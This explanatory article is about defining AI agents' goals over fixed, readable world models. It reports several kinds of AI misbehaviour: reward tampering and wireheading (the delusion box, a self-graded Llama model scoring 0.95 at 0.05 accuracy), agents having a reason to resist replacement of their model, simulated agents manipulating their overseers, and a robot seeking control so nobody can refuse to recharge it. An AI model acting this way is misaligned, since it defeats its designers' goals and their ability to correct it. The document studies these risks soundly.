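# Defining an AI agent's goals over the variables of a fixed world model

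## World models, goals and what it means to freeze a model

A world model is the part of an agent that represents the state of the world and predicts how actions change it. An agent with one can compare actions by their predicted results before taking any. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers mostly wrote the equations for these predictions by hand. Neural networks now learn to predict from raw data such as video, and "world model" usually means a learned one.

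Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, have proposed a further use for this component. Designers would define the agent's goal in terms of the model's internal variables, keep the model readable, and forbid the agent to change it. The researchers hope that the goal will then keep its original meaning and that people will be able to check what it means. These proposals differ considerably in what stays fixed, so the parts need names first.

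### The parts and the notation

At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which might be a camera image or a thermometer reading. The encoder is the component that turns observations into latent variables, quantities that the agent infers and does not observe directly. Together they make up the latent state $z_t$:

$$z_t = E(o_t)$$

A world model's ontology is the set of things, properties and states it can represent. If no setting of $z$ represents rain, rain is outside the ontology, and the agent cannot predict it or have a goal about it.

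A transition model $T$ (many papers call it the predictor or the dynamics model) takes the current latent state and an action $a$ and gives the probability of each possible next state $z'$. A utility function $U$ gives every state a score, and this function is the agent's goal. The planner searches for the action whose predicted results score highest:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_{z'} T(z' \mid z_t, a)\, U(z')$$

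For each action, the agent multiplies the score of every possible next state by that state's probability and adds up the products. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the largest one.

Real systems vary this procedure. Most planners look several steps ahead and search over sequences of actions. In model predictive control, a common method, the agent carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes again and replans. Many learned models predict a single next state, without probabilities. Many papers minimise a cost function instead of maximising a utility, which only reverses the sign. One observation is seldom enough to determine the state of the world, so an encoder may also take in the history, as the survey *World Models* (2026) notes of the Dreamer family of agents. In some designs the latent state is a probability distribution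 over hidden states, known as a belief state.

### A cold store with two states

In an invented example, a controller runs the cooling in a vaccine store and observes a thermometer on the wall. The condition of the vaccine inside the boxes is what matters, but the thermometer does not measure it, so it is a latent variable. The model's ontology has two states for the stock, warm and cold, and the encoder infers which one applies from the thermometer readings.

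The controller can choose strong or moderate cooling. According to its transition model, strong cooling leaves the stock cold with probability 0.99 and moderate cooling does so with probability 0.95, whichever state the stock starts in. The designers want cold stock, so they set $U(\text{cold}) = 1$ and $U(\text{warm}) = 0$. The planner's sums are short:

- strong cooling: $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$
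- moderate cooling: $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95$

The planner chooses strong cooling, and the exact scores don't matter as long as cold scores above warm. With two states, an action that gives cold stock with probability $p$ has expected utility $U(\text{warm}) + p\,[U(\text{cold}) - U(\text{warm})]$, which then rises with $p$. The goal is therefore only a preference for one of two words over the other, and the planner will use extra resources for any gain in $p$, however small.

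### Goals about inputs and goals about the world

The designers could instead have written a goal over the agent's inputs, such as a point for every low thermometer reading. The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, a theoretical construction by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that no computer can run. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it, AIXI treats every computable environment and reward function as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones exponentially more weight, and maximises expected cumulative reward over the weighted collection. Its model of the world is about as rich as a model could be, but its goal refers only to a number arriving through a reward channel. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, count this as a limitation because AIXI describes only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and for alignment one may want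 a utility function that a user can specify.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, concedes that a goal over inputs has one advantage. It never becomes undefined, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same however much the agent's picture of the world changes. He still rejects the approach because people build agents for the changes they make in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, produced by a system that the agent may find ways to manipulate.

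Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an encyclopedia entry on alignment, illustrates the trouble with an example in which the designers want one apricot on a plate. The agent gets a video feed of the room and a reward whenever a human observer sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. While the agent's abilities are limited, it can get the reward only by putting an apricot there, so pursuing the reward achieves what the designers want. A more capable agent could instead alter the link between the physical button and the signal it receives, or take over the reward channel outright. *Environmental goals* concludes that a goal defined as a simple function of direct inputs will not scale to advanced agents, and recasts the task as pointing the agent at a latent cause of its sense data. Taylor and colleagues (2016) include this task, which they call generalizable environmental goals, among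 their eight research topics in alignment.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the argument formal with a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its own observations with any others. Hibbard (2011) sets out their reasoning in *Model-based Utility Functions*. A reward-maximising agent that uses the box receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while one that does not use it averages less. Once the agent is sure enough that the box exists, using it has the higher expected reward. Africa and Ting (2025) proved a related result in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They separate the implemented reward, a function of observations, from the intended reward, a function of the true latent state. Suppose one action always forces the implemented reward to its maximum of 1, and honest work never earns more than some $r < 1$ per step. Then the manipulating action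 is better by at least $1 - r$ in every state, however heavily the agent discounts the future.

They also trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of about 0.95 on a summarisation task with accuracy near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external grading. The experimenters gave the model access to its reward channel, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent would discover such a channel on its own. It does show that a model can learn the shortcut through ordinary training once it is available.

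Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two steps: infer a model of the environment from the history of actions and observations, then score the states of that model. If $h$ is the history and $q$ the model the agent has learned, then

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

where $z$ now ranges over possible histories of the model's internal states. His example has an environment of three true-or-false variables, two of them visible. The agent scores 1 when one of its actions matches the hidden third variable. Another action lets it overwrite both of its observations, which amounts to a delusion box. Hibbard proves that an agent that has learned the right model leaves this action alone, because an agent that blinds itself estimates the hidden variable less well and so expects a lower score.

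The proof depends on a 1 per cent chance at each step that the environment departs from its usual pattern, so old information becomes outdated. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model has nothing more to learn from its sensors, so, as Hibbard points out, its goal gives it no reason to keep them working. He gives two worked examples but no general theorem.

The same contrast would arise in the cold store if the controller could also blow cold air over the thermometer alone. This would score as highly as cooling the store under a goal about readings, but lower under the goal about stock, provided the transition model predicts that the stock stays warm when only the thermometer is chilled.

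### Three properties that people run together

A world model can be fixed, it can be inspectable, and the agent's goal can be written in its variables. These are separate properties, and existing systems have some without the others.

A robot controller in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) uses a frozen image encoder. The encoder divides each image into 256 patches and converts each patch into 1,280 numbers, for a total of more than 300,000 per image. The user gives the goal as an image, which the encoder also converts, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal in this latent space. The goal is therefore defined over the latent variables of a fixed encoder, but nobody can say what an individual variable stands for.

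Code world models are readable, but nothing keeps them fixed. A language model writes a program that simulates the environment, and the planner runs the program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes the result as something people can inspect, replay and verify independently of the language model that wrote it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) likewise contrasts such symbolic simulation with opaque latent states, and adds that the agents repeatedly rewrite and refine their simulators, which takes substantial computation. A readable simulator also doesn't require the goal to be defined over its variables, since a planner could use it to search for whatever maximises a reward signal.

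The goal of Hibbard's agent is defined over its model's variables, although the model is neither fixed nor known in advance. The designer supplies a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for a matching structure in its learned model. The match may change as the agent learns, or fail altogether. Designers can write both the model and the goal before the agent starts only if they know the environment completely, as with chess.

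The safety case needs all three properties. If the goal's variables are fixed but unreadable, the goal may keep its meaning forever without anyone knowing what it means. If people can read the model but the agent can revise it, their inspection is valid only until the next revision. And if the goal is defined by the reward channel, a reviewer can approve every line of the model and still learn little about what the agent will do to that channel.

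### Four things that can be fixed

The lightest form of freezing fixes only the encoder. DINO-WM, one of the systems collected by Maes and colleagues, keeps a pretrained image encoder unchanged and learns only the predictor, whereas PLDM learns both together. With the encoder fixed, the same image always yields the same latent state, but predictions can still improve. In the cold store, the rule for inferring "warm" or "cold" from thermometer readings would stay fixed, but the values 0.99 and 0.95 could change with experience.

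Designers can also fix the whole model, including both the encoder and the transition model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines its planning problem with a fixed model and objective, so that only the planner's working state changes, such as its current candidate plan. A freeze used as a safety measure would last as long as the agent is in use, not just for one search. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an online essay, proposes a drastic variant in which designers extract the world model from an advanced AI, discard the rest, and either train a new decision-making component on top or write a search algorithm by hand. Its author acknowledges that the extracted model might never become more capable than it was on extraction, but expects that designers could program in some means of improvement.

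A third arrangement fixes only the ontology used for evaluation, while a separate model makes the predictions and keeps learning. The designers defined $U$ over the old ontology, $O_0$, and the predictive model uses a new one, $O_1$. De Blanc connects the two with a translation map $\phi$, a function from the states of $O_1$ to those of $O_0$, and scores a new state $s$ as $U(\phi(s))$. The cold-store controller could then keep learning about compressors and door seals, as long as it converted each predicted situation into "warm" or "cold" before scoring it. *Stable Pointers to Value II* discusses a similar-sounding alternative that fixes a set of labelled examples instead. A classifier reads the model's state and judges whether it meets the goal, and whenever the model changes, the classifier learns again from scratch on the same examples. The terms in which the goal is expressed may therefore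 change.

Finally, everything can stay fixed between reviewed versions. The agent acts with one model for a period while its developers retrain and inspect the model offline, and they then deploy the next version with a goal they have rechecked. The closest precedent in the early literature is Hibbard's suggestion that an agent alternate between learning its model and pursuing its goal. In his scheme, though, the timing of each switch depends on how accurate the model's predictions are, and there is no human review in between.

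*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that an agent may have an instrumental reason to prevent its model from being replaced between versions if the agent evaluates the future with its current model and foresees that a different model will determine its later actions. According to the same analysis, this reason disappears if the agent plans as though its current model will keep choosing its actions, assuming that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

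### What freezing is supposed to buy

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* also illustrates the first promised benefit, that the goal keeps its meaning. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model may store that belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), because training a predictor doesn't determine the order of the states. If the reward function returns the first number, the same belief gives a reward of 0.9 under the first model but 0.1 under the second, where the agent does best by making state 2 likely. Switching models therefore reverses the goal, even though the world and the reward function stay the same. Tampering by the agent or routine further training could cause this switch, but neither can if the model is fixed.

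The second benefit is that people can check the goal. De Blanc observes that a programmer who assigns utilities by hand must first understand the ontology, which is normal if the programmer designed it but much less certain if an agent learned it. A stable model makes the task possible in principle, because a given belief state keeps the same relation to the world over time. People may still make mistakes, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a reward function assigns the wrong reward to some belief states, the agent has an incentive to seek out exactly those states. Finding the variable that stands for what people care about is also difficult, and alignment researchers call this the pointers problem.

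Checking the written design for the cold store would take minutes, because it contains only two states, a rule for reading the thermometer, four probabilities and a preference for "cold" over "warm". A refrigeration engineer could review all of it, dispute the 0.95, and know that the controller will still be using the same design next year.

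## Building a world model that people can read

A refrigeration engineer could review the cold-store controller because its designers wrote the model by hand, with only two states. Nobody could write a model of a hospital or an economy that way. Designers who want a readable model of the wider world must either decipher one that an AI has already learned or find a process that produces a readable one. Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, has proposed each approach in turn.

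### Deciphering a model that an AI has learned

Ruthenis's earlier proposal, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, starts from a thought experiment in which developers have tools for reading and editing an advanced AI's world model, but its plans, habits and values stay opaque. He argues that these tools would be enough to align the AI, because developers could find the variable they meant in the model and define the goal over that instead of over sense data.

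Ruthenis describes three ways to do so. Developers could keep the existing AI and train it further until its goal refers to the right variable rather than a shallow correlate. They could instead extract the model and train a new policy, the component that chooses actions, which cannot inherit the old AI's goals. Or they could write a search procedure over the extracted model by hand. He thinks the third option gives developers the most control, and expects the procedure to be fairly simple, since it mainly draws on knowledge the model already contains. For an extracted model that stops improving, he proposes programming in some way to improve it, perhaps using what the model already knows about learning. People would have to read the model again after each improvement.

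Ruthenis concentrates on the world model because he expects it to be the most orderly part of an advanced AI. The planner and every learned habit must look up concepts in it, and nobody can predict which facts a plan will need. He reasons that the model must therefore store its concepts in one consistent format, and that anyone who worked out the format could read the whole model without decoding each concept separately. Habits and values need consistent inputs and outputs, but training can leave their inner workings messy.

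Ruthenis cites evidence from language models that counts against a unified world model. With ROME, a technique for editing single facts inside a language model, researchers can change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The edited model then writes about the tower as if it stood in Rome. If the model kept all its facts about Rome in one place, it should also mention the tower when prompted about Rome, but it doesn't. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have missed a unified structure that is already there, or that the structure appears only in more capable systems. He supports this with arguments about what planning requires and with a theory of human consciousness, not with measurements of AI systems.

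### The natural abstraction hypothesis

People could decipher a model only if it contained concepts they could recognise or learn. One reason to expect such concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners converge on the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours them. Alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell are developing the mathematics of this hypothesis.

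Their standard example is a gas in a closed box. Collisions magnify any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving, so after a short time an observer can predict nothing about the motion beyond what follows from the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. John Wentworth (2025) points out in *The Plan* that this is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, however its mind works. All of them would have reason to keep track of the same few quantities.

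In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that its concepts are also in another agent's model. Alice and Bob have different models but make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two regions of the gas. Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is "natural" if it satisfies two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that for anyone who knows $\Lambda$, one part gives no further information about the other.

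$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The second is redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

Here $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains once $X_1$ is known. The temperature of the gas approximately satisfies both conditions, because it can be estimated from any moderately large region, and regions far enough apart share no other information.

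Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that also accounts for everything the two parts share. Both parts carry the information in $\Lambda$, so it is among the things they share, and Bob's latent must include it. They also prove the converse. Bob could use the raw contents of either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, so Alice can be certain of a translation only if each part alone determines her concept.

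The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In the worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. Knowing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

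In the cold store, boxes that have stood together for days share a temperature, so measuring any one of them gives the temperature of the rest. "Cold" therefore has a good chance of translating into a better model, but "spoiled" is less likely to. If one box spent an hour on a hot loading dock, the other boxes provide no evidence of it, so spoilage is not a natural latent over the boxes. It might still be one over the vials inside that box. Whether spoilage is a natural latent depends on how one divides the world into parts, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on a division.

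Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that a natural latent need not exist for a given pair of observables. The theorem does not establish that real learners use natural latents when they do exist. For that, Wentworth and Lorell cite indirect evidence: babies learn words from a handful of examples, researchers find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and separately trained networks can often be merged. This evidence makes considerable overlap on everyday concepts plausible, but we can infer much less from it about the concepts of a system that understands the world better than people do.

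In his 2025 update, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold and says the main effort has moved to finding the next one. The theory explains a lot about which information must pass between parts of a system, but much less about how to represent it. It also doesn't supply the laws that connect high-level variables, which a world model needs to predict anything. He considers the question of how neural networks represent the structure of their environment "much more wide open". Some readers are less impressed. One commenter sees a slightly better understanding of toy cases, and compares the search for a formula for good concepts to a search for the formula for a strong economy.

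### A process that outputs a readable model

*Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) describes a plan that no longer depends on deciphering a neural network. Ruthenis wants a process that turns a large and varied body of data into a world model written in symbols, with no agent attached. People would extract knowledge from the model, such as how to enhance human intelligence or solve alignment itself. He compares reading it to understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

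Ruthenis begins his argument that such a model is possible by noting that people understand economies and organisms despite their tiny working memory. They break a system into parts, understand each part, and then understand the whole in terms of the parts. He infers that the world can be described in "locally simple" steps, each of which is easy for someone who has mastered the ones before. He concedes that people can't trace their own concepts down to individual neurons, but he would be satisfied with a model that people could understand as well as they understand their own world models.

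The next step is compression. Ruthenis argues that the shortest complete description of the world would have the layered structure people find readable, because a description that never repeats itself must state shared information once, at a higher level. A powerful enough compression process should therefore discover the world's abstractions. To keep the description readable, he would measure its length in a language people already know, such as Python.

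Python may be a poor language for describing the universe, and the process might do better by defining a new one, $\ell$, and writing the model in that. For a body of data $D$, it would then minimise

$$L_{\text{Python}}(\ell) + L_{\ell}(D)$$

where the first term is the length of the Python code that defines the new language and the second is the length of the data's description in it. Ruthenis claims that people could still learn such a language. The first term penalises long definitions, which should exclude anything like a neural network, since the code would have to list every parameter. He expects the cheapest definition to be a chain of locally simple ones that begins in plain Python. A reader could pick any term in the model, follow its definition back to familiar code, and then work forward again, learning new terms along the way.

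The agenda depends heavily on this claim, but short definitions aren't always easy to understand. In "code golf", programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task, and the winning entries are notoriously hard to read. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes that practical adjustments will deal with it. A commenter on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* raises a more basic objection. If the lowest-level laws of physics are very simple, then those laws plus the initial conditions already generate all of history, and adding higher-level concepts only makes the description longer. The commenter allows that constant random noise might change this. Limited computing power might also change it, because no real process could simulate a hospital from its particles. But then the argument has to be about descriptions that take little computation to use, and the shortest description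 may not be one of them.

Ruthenis also has to explain how anyone could find this description in a reasonable time. He points again to people, who build their models with modest resources, and to the fact that any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length. The interpreter limits how much longer the readable version has to be, but not how long the search takes. Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models directly had little success, and Ruthenis thinks this is because symbolic structures are hard to search. His process could use neural networks or anything else along the way, as long as its output is symbolic.

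Another commenter cites a theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg, which shows that more powerful predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis replies that a complex model can still be readable. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can easily use it by looking up one article at a time.

He divides the remaining work into three subproblems:

- **Abstraction-learning** means finding the high-level concept that a given set of low-level variables implements, such as the cell that a set of molecules makes up. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* sets this up with complete particle-by-particle histories of imaginary universes, which a system has to map to their shortest descriptions. Ruthenis thinks a solution will sort the information in the variables into what only one of them carries, what several repeat, and what only a combination reveals. He considers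 the theory well developed and the problem highly tractable.
- **Truesight** is his name for recognising a known concept when it turns up in new variables. The text on a news site's front page refers to different events each day, so no fixed rule connects the words to what they describe. He has a conceptual understanding of this problem but has not formalised it.
- **Dataset-assembly** means cutting raw data into samples that share a structure. Abstraction-learning needs many such samples, and recognising them requires truesight, which in turn requires a stock of abstractions. Breaking this circle is the least developed part of the agenda, and *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* confirms that he had done little work on it.

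Ruthenis's optimistic estimate for the whole programme was three to five years. Public signs of progress since then are scarce. As of late March 2026, he had not published a top-level post on the forum LessWrong since finishing the series in September 2025. This is weak evidence that the work has stalled, because he thinks it is dangerous to publish detailed sketches of powerful compression algorithms. Funders have continued to support him. According to the project's funding page, *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant of $50,000. Thomas Larsen had earlier given $40,000 because he thought the agenda would matter a great deal if it succeeded, though he considered that unlikely.

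### World models written as programs

Researchers who build game-playing agents have produced readable world models on a small scale, and *Code World Model* (2026) lists several. In WorldCoder, a language-model agent writes a Python simulator and corrects it as it interacts with the environment. Dainese and colleagues guide the code-writing with a tree search over candidate programs. Curtis and colleagues infer probabilistic programs for environments the agent can only partly observe.

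*Tycho* (2026) applies the idea to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small grid games whose rules the player has to work out. The agent writes a program that sets up the state at the start of each level, updates it after every action and draws the predicted grid. The planner works on this explicit state, which can include things the grid doesn't currently show, such as a counter or a selected tool. The program may leave a cell blank if the evidence doesn't determine it, so *Tycho* reports both the share of cells the program fills in and the accuracy of those cells. Programs suit these games because the observations are discrete, many of the rules are algorithmic, and developers can trace a mistake to an exact cell. *Tycho* notes that neural models can represent rich continuous dynamics, which the grid games don't require.

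Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, tested a similar approach on four Atari games. A parser reads the objects in each game, such as the player, enemies and items, from the game's memory. A language model then receives selected examples of how the objects changed, along with a file that describes the layout, the object types and the possible actions, and writes a single program to update everything. To test the program, the experimenters ran it and the real game from the same state, holding one action for 8 frames (16 in Skiing). They counted a hit only if the player ended up at exactly the same screen position in both. On states from a session of random play, which the language model had not seen, the share of hits was as follows:

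| Game | Mind-Studio | PoE-World | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Skiing | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Alien | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

PoE-World is an earlier system that combines many small programmed rules with learned weights. In the last column, a language model predicts the outcome without writing a program.

The experimenters also had a language model play the games, using these predictions to preview its actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game, Mind-Studio correctly previewed 49 per cent of the actions that the main planner chose, compared with 0.3 per cent for PoE-World. But the planner reached the same five of eight subgoals with previews from Mind-Studio, PoE-World or the real game. In Assault, it scored 84 with Mind-Studio and 21 with previews from the real game. Perfect previews shouldn't lead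 to worse play than imperfect ones, so much of the difference is probably chance. Across all games and planners, the more accurate of two learned sources gave better results in 16 of 56 comparisons, equal results in 28 and worse results in 12.

The subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge are a small working example of goals defined over readable variables. Each is a short Python function over the positions and states of objects. The subgoal of obtaining the key, for example, is met when the key disappears from the scene and the inventory count goes up by one. The experimenters evaluate these functions on the real game state and never on the program's predictions, so an error in the program can lead to a bad plan but can't cause a subgoal to be counted as met when it wasn't.

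These methods are still far from modeling the open world. The games in *Mind-Studio* have at most 20 types of object and 8 actions, and the program is deterministic, so it cannot represent an enemy that moves at random. OneLife (Khan and colleagues, ICLR 2026) addresses the problem of randomness by inferring symbolic models of such environments from unguided exploration. In Dong and colleagues' system, people also supply much of the ontology, since the parser determines what counts as an object. When the experimenters withheld the descriptive file, the main language model's accuracy at predicting one step ahead in Montezuma's Revenge fell from 0.46 to 0.24. An Atari game is also itself a program, so a correct and reasonably short program for it must exist. Nobody knows whether the same is true of the world, which is why Ruthenis needs the natural abstraction hypothesis.

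A commenter on *Research Agenda* who works on program induction (inferring programs from examples) says the agenda would need a major revolution in that field, if not a complete solution. The commenter also asks whether research on natural abstractions has produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis answers that the right tools can make a daunting problem easy, and gives the example that before the car, travelling at 120 km/h might have looked like a problem for horse breeders. He offers to give his specific reasons for optimism in private, so outsiders have little to evaluate.

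### Which concepts the model would contain

A fully readable model might still describe the world in terms that don't suit the designers' goal. Ruthenis observes that one world supports several incompatible hierarchies of concepts. A learner that groups people by country learns concepts of ethnicities, while one that groups them by industry learns concepts such as "mathematician" and "artist". Nobody can recover "mathematician" from a set of ethnicities, yet both hierarchies are useful and reflect real regularities. He doesn't see this as a serious problem, because all these concepts come from the structure of the world, and a model can hold them in separate layers.

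One commenter on the essay thinks the problem is serious. A model may contain several variables that roughly match one human concept and none that match another, and training influences which variables it learns. Developers who search a finished model for a good goal may therefore not find the right variable, so they would have to consider the goal while the model is still learning. Ruthenis agrees that an AI learns only the layers it has a use for, but expects most of the targets he has in mind to be more definite than "human values". The commenter's point applies more strongly to a frozen model than to the AI under discussion, because a frozen model, unlike one that keeps learning, can't add a missing layer later.

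Another commenter is very optimistic about finding variables for objects such as chairs but very pessimistic about "human values". The commenter thinks even "humans" looks hard if the concept has to cover unusual cases, such as a person's mind running on a computer. Ruthenis replies that every advanced AI can still learn a complicated concept, as it would with human psychology. But he doesn't particularly expect "human values" to be a natural abstraction, and would rather aim an AI at the process of moral philosophy, doing what its operators mean, or corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction).

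A commenter on *The Plan* suggests that values might differ from chairs because concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like human ones. An AI with another design would then have less reason to form them. The gas example doesn't address this concern, because it works by leaving out the observer's mind. If the commenter is right, the pointers problem would be harder for values than for chairs. Designers who want only a safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, might need only concepts closer to chairs.

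The 2025 agenda partly avoids the difficulty, because people would consult the model for knowledge about biology or mathematics, and no agent would need a concept of human values. Ruthenis says on its funding page that the process only has to structure the model so that people can study it, and doesn't have to locate the human ontology. Anyone who defined an agent's goal over that model would still have to find the variables that matter.

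### Whether the process itself is safe

A model powerful enough to be useful would be the product of very strong optimisation, and Ruthenis regards strongly optimised things as inherently dangerous even if they aren't agents. He hopes that an "inert" model is possible, and says he might curtail the agenda if building one turns out harder than he expects. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes one way the attempt could go wrong. Developers usually train a predictor to answer particular questions, so it must simulate the world, find the relevant facts and put them in terms people understand. If the simulation is complex enough, finding and translating the facts might require general intelligence, and a system that has it might develop goals of its own.

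One commenter on *Research Agenda* doubts that a good world model can be built without an agent. The commenter argues that there are endless facts to discover even about the wrinkles in a shirt, and that only something with goals has a reason to study one question over another. Ruthenis would have people choose the training data and combine the model's concepts themselves, so that any goals the process needs would be theirs. Another commenter worries that other developers could attach a powerful new learning method to an agent, as happened with language models. Ruthenis would share the sensitive parts only with trusted people, though he says he is painfully aware of how such plans have gone before.

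The longest exchange is about agents inside the model. Much of what happens in the world depends on the decisions of people and organisations, so an accurate model must represent them. A sufficiently detailed representation of a clever agent might act like one, and might realise that it is in a simulation and try to influence the people outside. Ruthenis suggests leaving agents out of the data and modelling only physics or biology. He also expects a good model to predict most agents through abstractions, without simulating them in detail. The commenter doubts that anyone could remove the traces of agents from the data, since people chose which observations to record, and thinks that a model without agents would be extremely unreliable.

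Ruthenis has considered mixing in synthetic data to hide facts about human minds and the real world's physics, so that a hostile agent inside the model would find it harder to manipulate the people reading the model. He thinks this might barely work for mathematics, but probably not for physics or biology. He notes that if such manipulation were possible, people could not rely on reading the model to establish that it was safe before running it.

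## Planning towards a fixed target in a learned latent space

Ruthenis wants people to read the world model before attaching an agent to it. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and a founder of the company AMI Labs, designs the whole agent at once, and its world model is a neural network that keeps learning. He would instead hold fixed the cost function, which scores the states the model predicts. LeCun and other researchers have since built simpler robot controllers with the opposite arrangement, in which the encoder never changes and the user supplies a new goal for every task.

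### LeCun's architecture

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could reason and plan. He proposes an agent made of several modules, including a perception module (the encoder), a world model and an actor (the planner). A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the current task.

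The cost module gives each state a single number, the agent's "discomfort". According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of a built-in rule. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent can account for consequences beyond the few steps it simulates.

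LeCun suggests several terms for a robot's intrinsic cost. Some are based on simple measurements, such as excessive force on a joint, dangerous heat or a low battery. Others are closer to social instincts and would make people's company and praise rewarding to the robot and their pain unpleasant. He also mentions curiosity, which would lead the agent into varied situations from which the world model can learn.

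LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may change the intrinsic cost, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. But he also lets the configurator modulate it, so that the agent behaves differently at different times. He sets no limit on how far the configurator can turn a term down, and a term that penalises human pain would give little protection if it could be turned down to almost nothing.

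### How the agent finds a plan

The agent starts from the encoded observation $\hat z_0$ and compares sequences of actions by their predicted cost. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, divides the cost of a sequence in two. The task objective measures how far the outcome is from the goal. The guardrails are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and they apply to every predicted state along the way. For a plan of $N$ steps, the simplest way to write this is

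$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(\hat z_N) + \sum_{t=1}^{N} C_{\text{guard}}(\hat z_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = T(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

LeCun points out that this is ordinary model predictive control, and that the search could use anything from gradient descent to tree search. Where the world is unpredictable, the agent can consider several possible outcomes and plan for the average or the worst of them. For long tasks, he proposes a hierarchy of world models in which each level sets the goals of the one below and every level has guardrails. For example, someone travelling from an office at New York University to Paris first plans to reach the airport, then plans to take a taxi there, and then plans to go down to the street.

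If the guardrails are terms added to the task cost, the agent can violate one to lower the total. Suppose the designers of the cold store add a guardrail cost of 10 for freezing the vaccine. One plan avoids freezing and has a task cost of 12, so its total is 12. Another freezes the stock and has a task cost of 1, so its total is 11. The planner therefore freezes the vaccine, whereas a hard constraint against freezing would have ruled out the second plan. LeCun's wording fits either version, since he describes an agent that minimises its objectives and also one that plans "subject to" guardrails.

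In colloquium slides, LeCun (2022) adds a fast policy that is trained on the plans the agent has found and can act without a search. An agent using this policy would skip the step at which the guardrails apply, so its safety would depend on how well the policy had imitated the earlier plans, unless designers added a separate check.

LeCun still held this position in April 2026. In a lecture at Brown University, *World Models*, he presented the complete architecture as a long-term vision, in which the agent again searches for actions that complete a task while guardrails implement the safety constraints. AMI Labs likewise promises "controllable and safe" systems that plan subject to guardrails, with applications in industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. LeCun contrasts this with agents built on language models, which in his view go straight from a situation to an action and can't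 predict the action's effects. But some agents of this kind, including game-playing systems in the previous section, write a simulator and plan with it.

He also recommends abandoning reinforcement learning, except to adjust the critic or the world model when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome. His world model would therefore keep changing after the designers had written their guardrails.

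### A fixed cost that reads changing variables

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that including hunger, pain or curiosity in the intrinsic cost would give the agent a reason to seek control over its situation. For example, a robot that wants a full battery benefits from making sure that nobody can refuse to recharge it.

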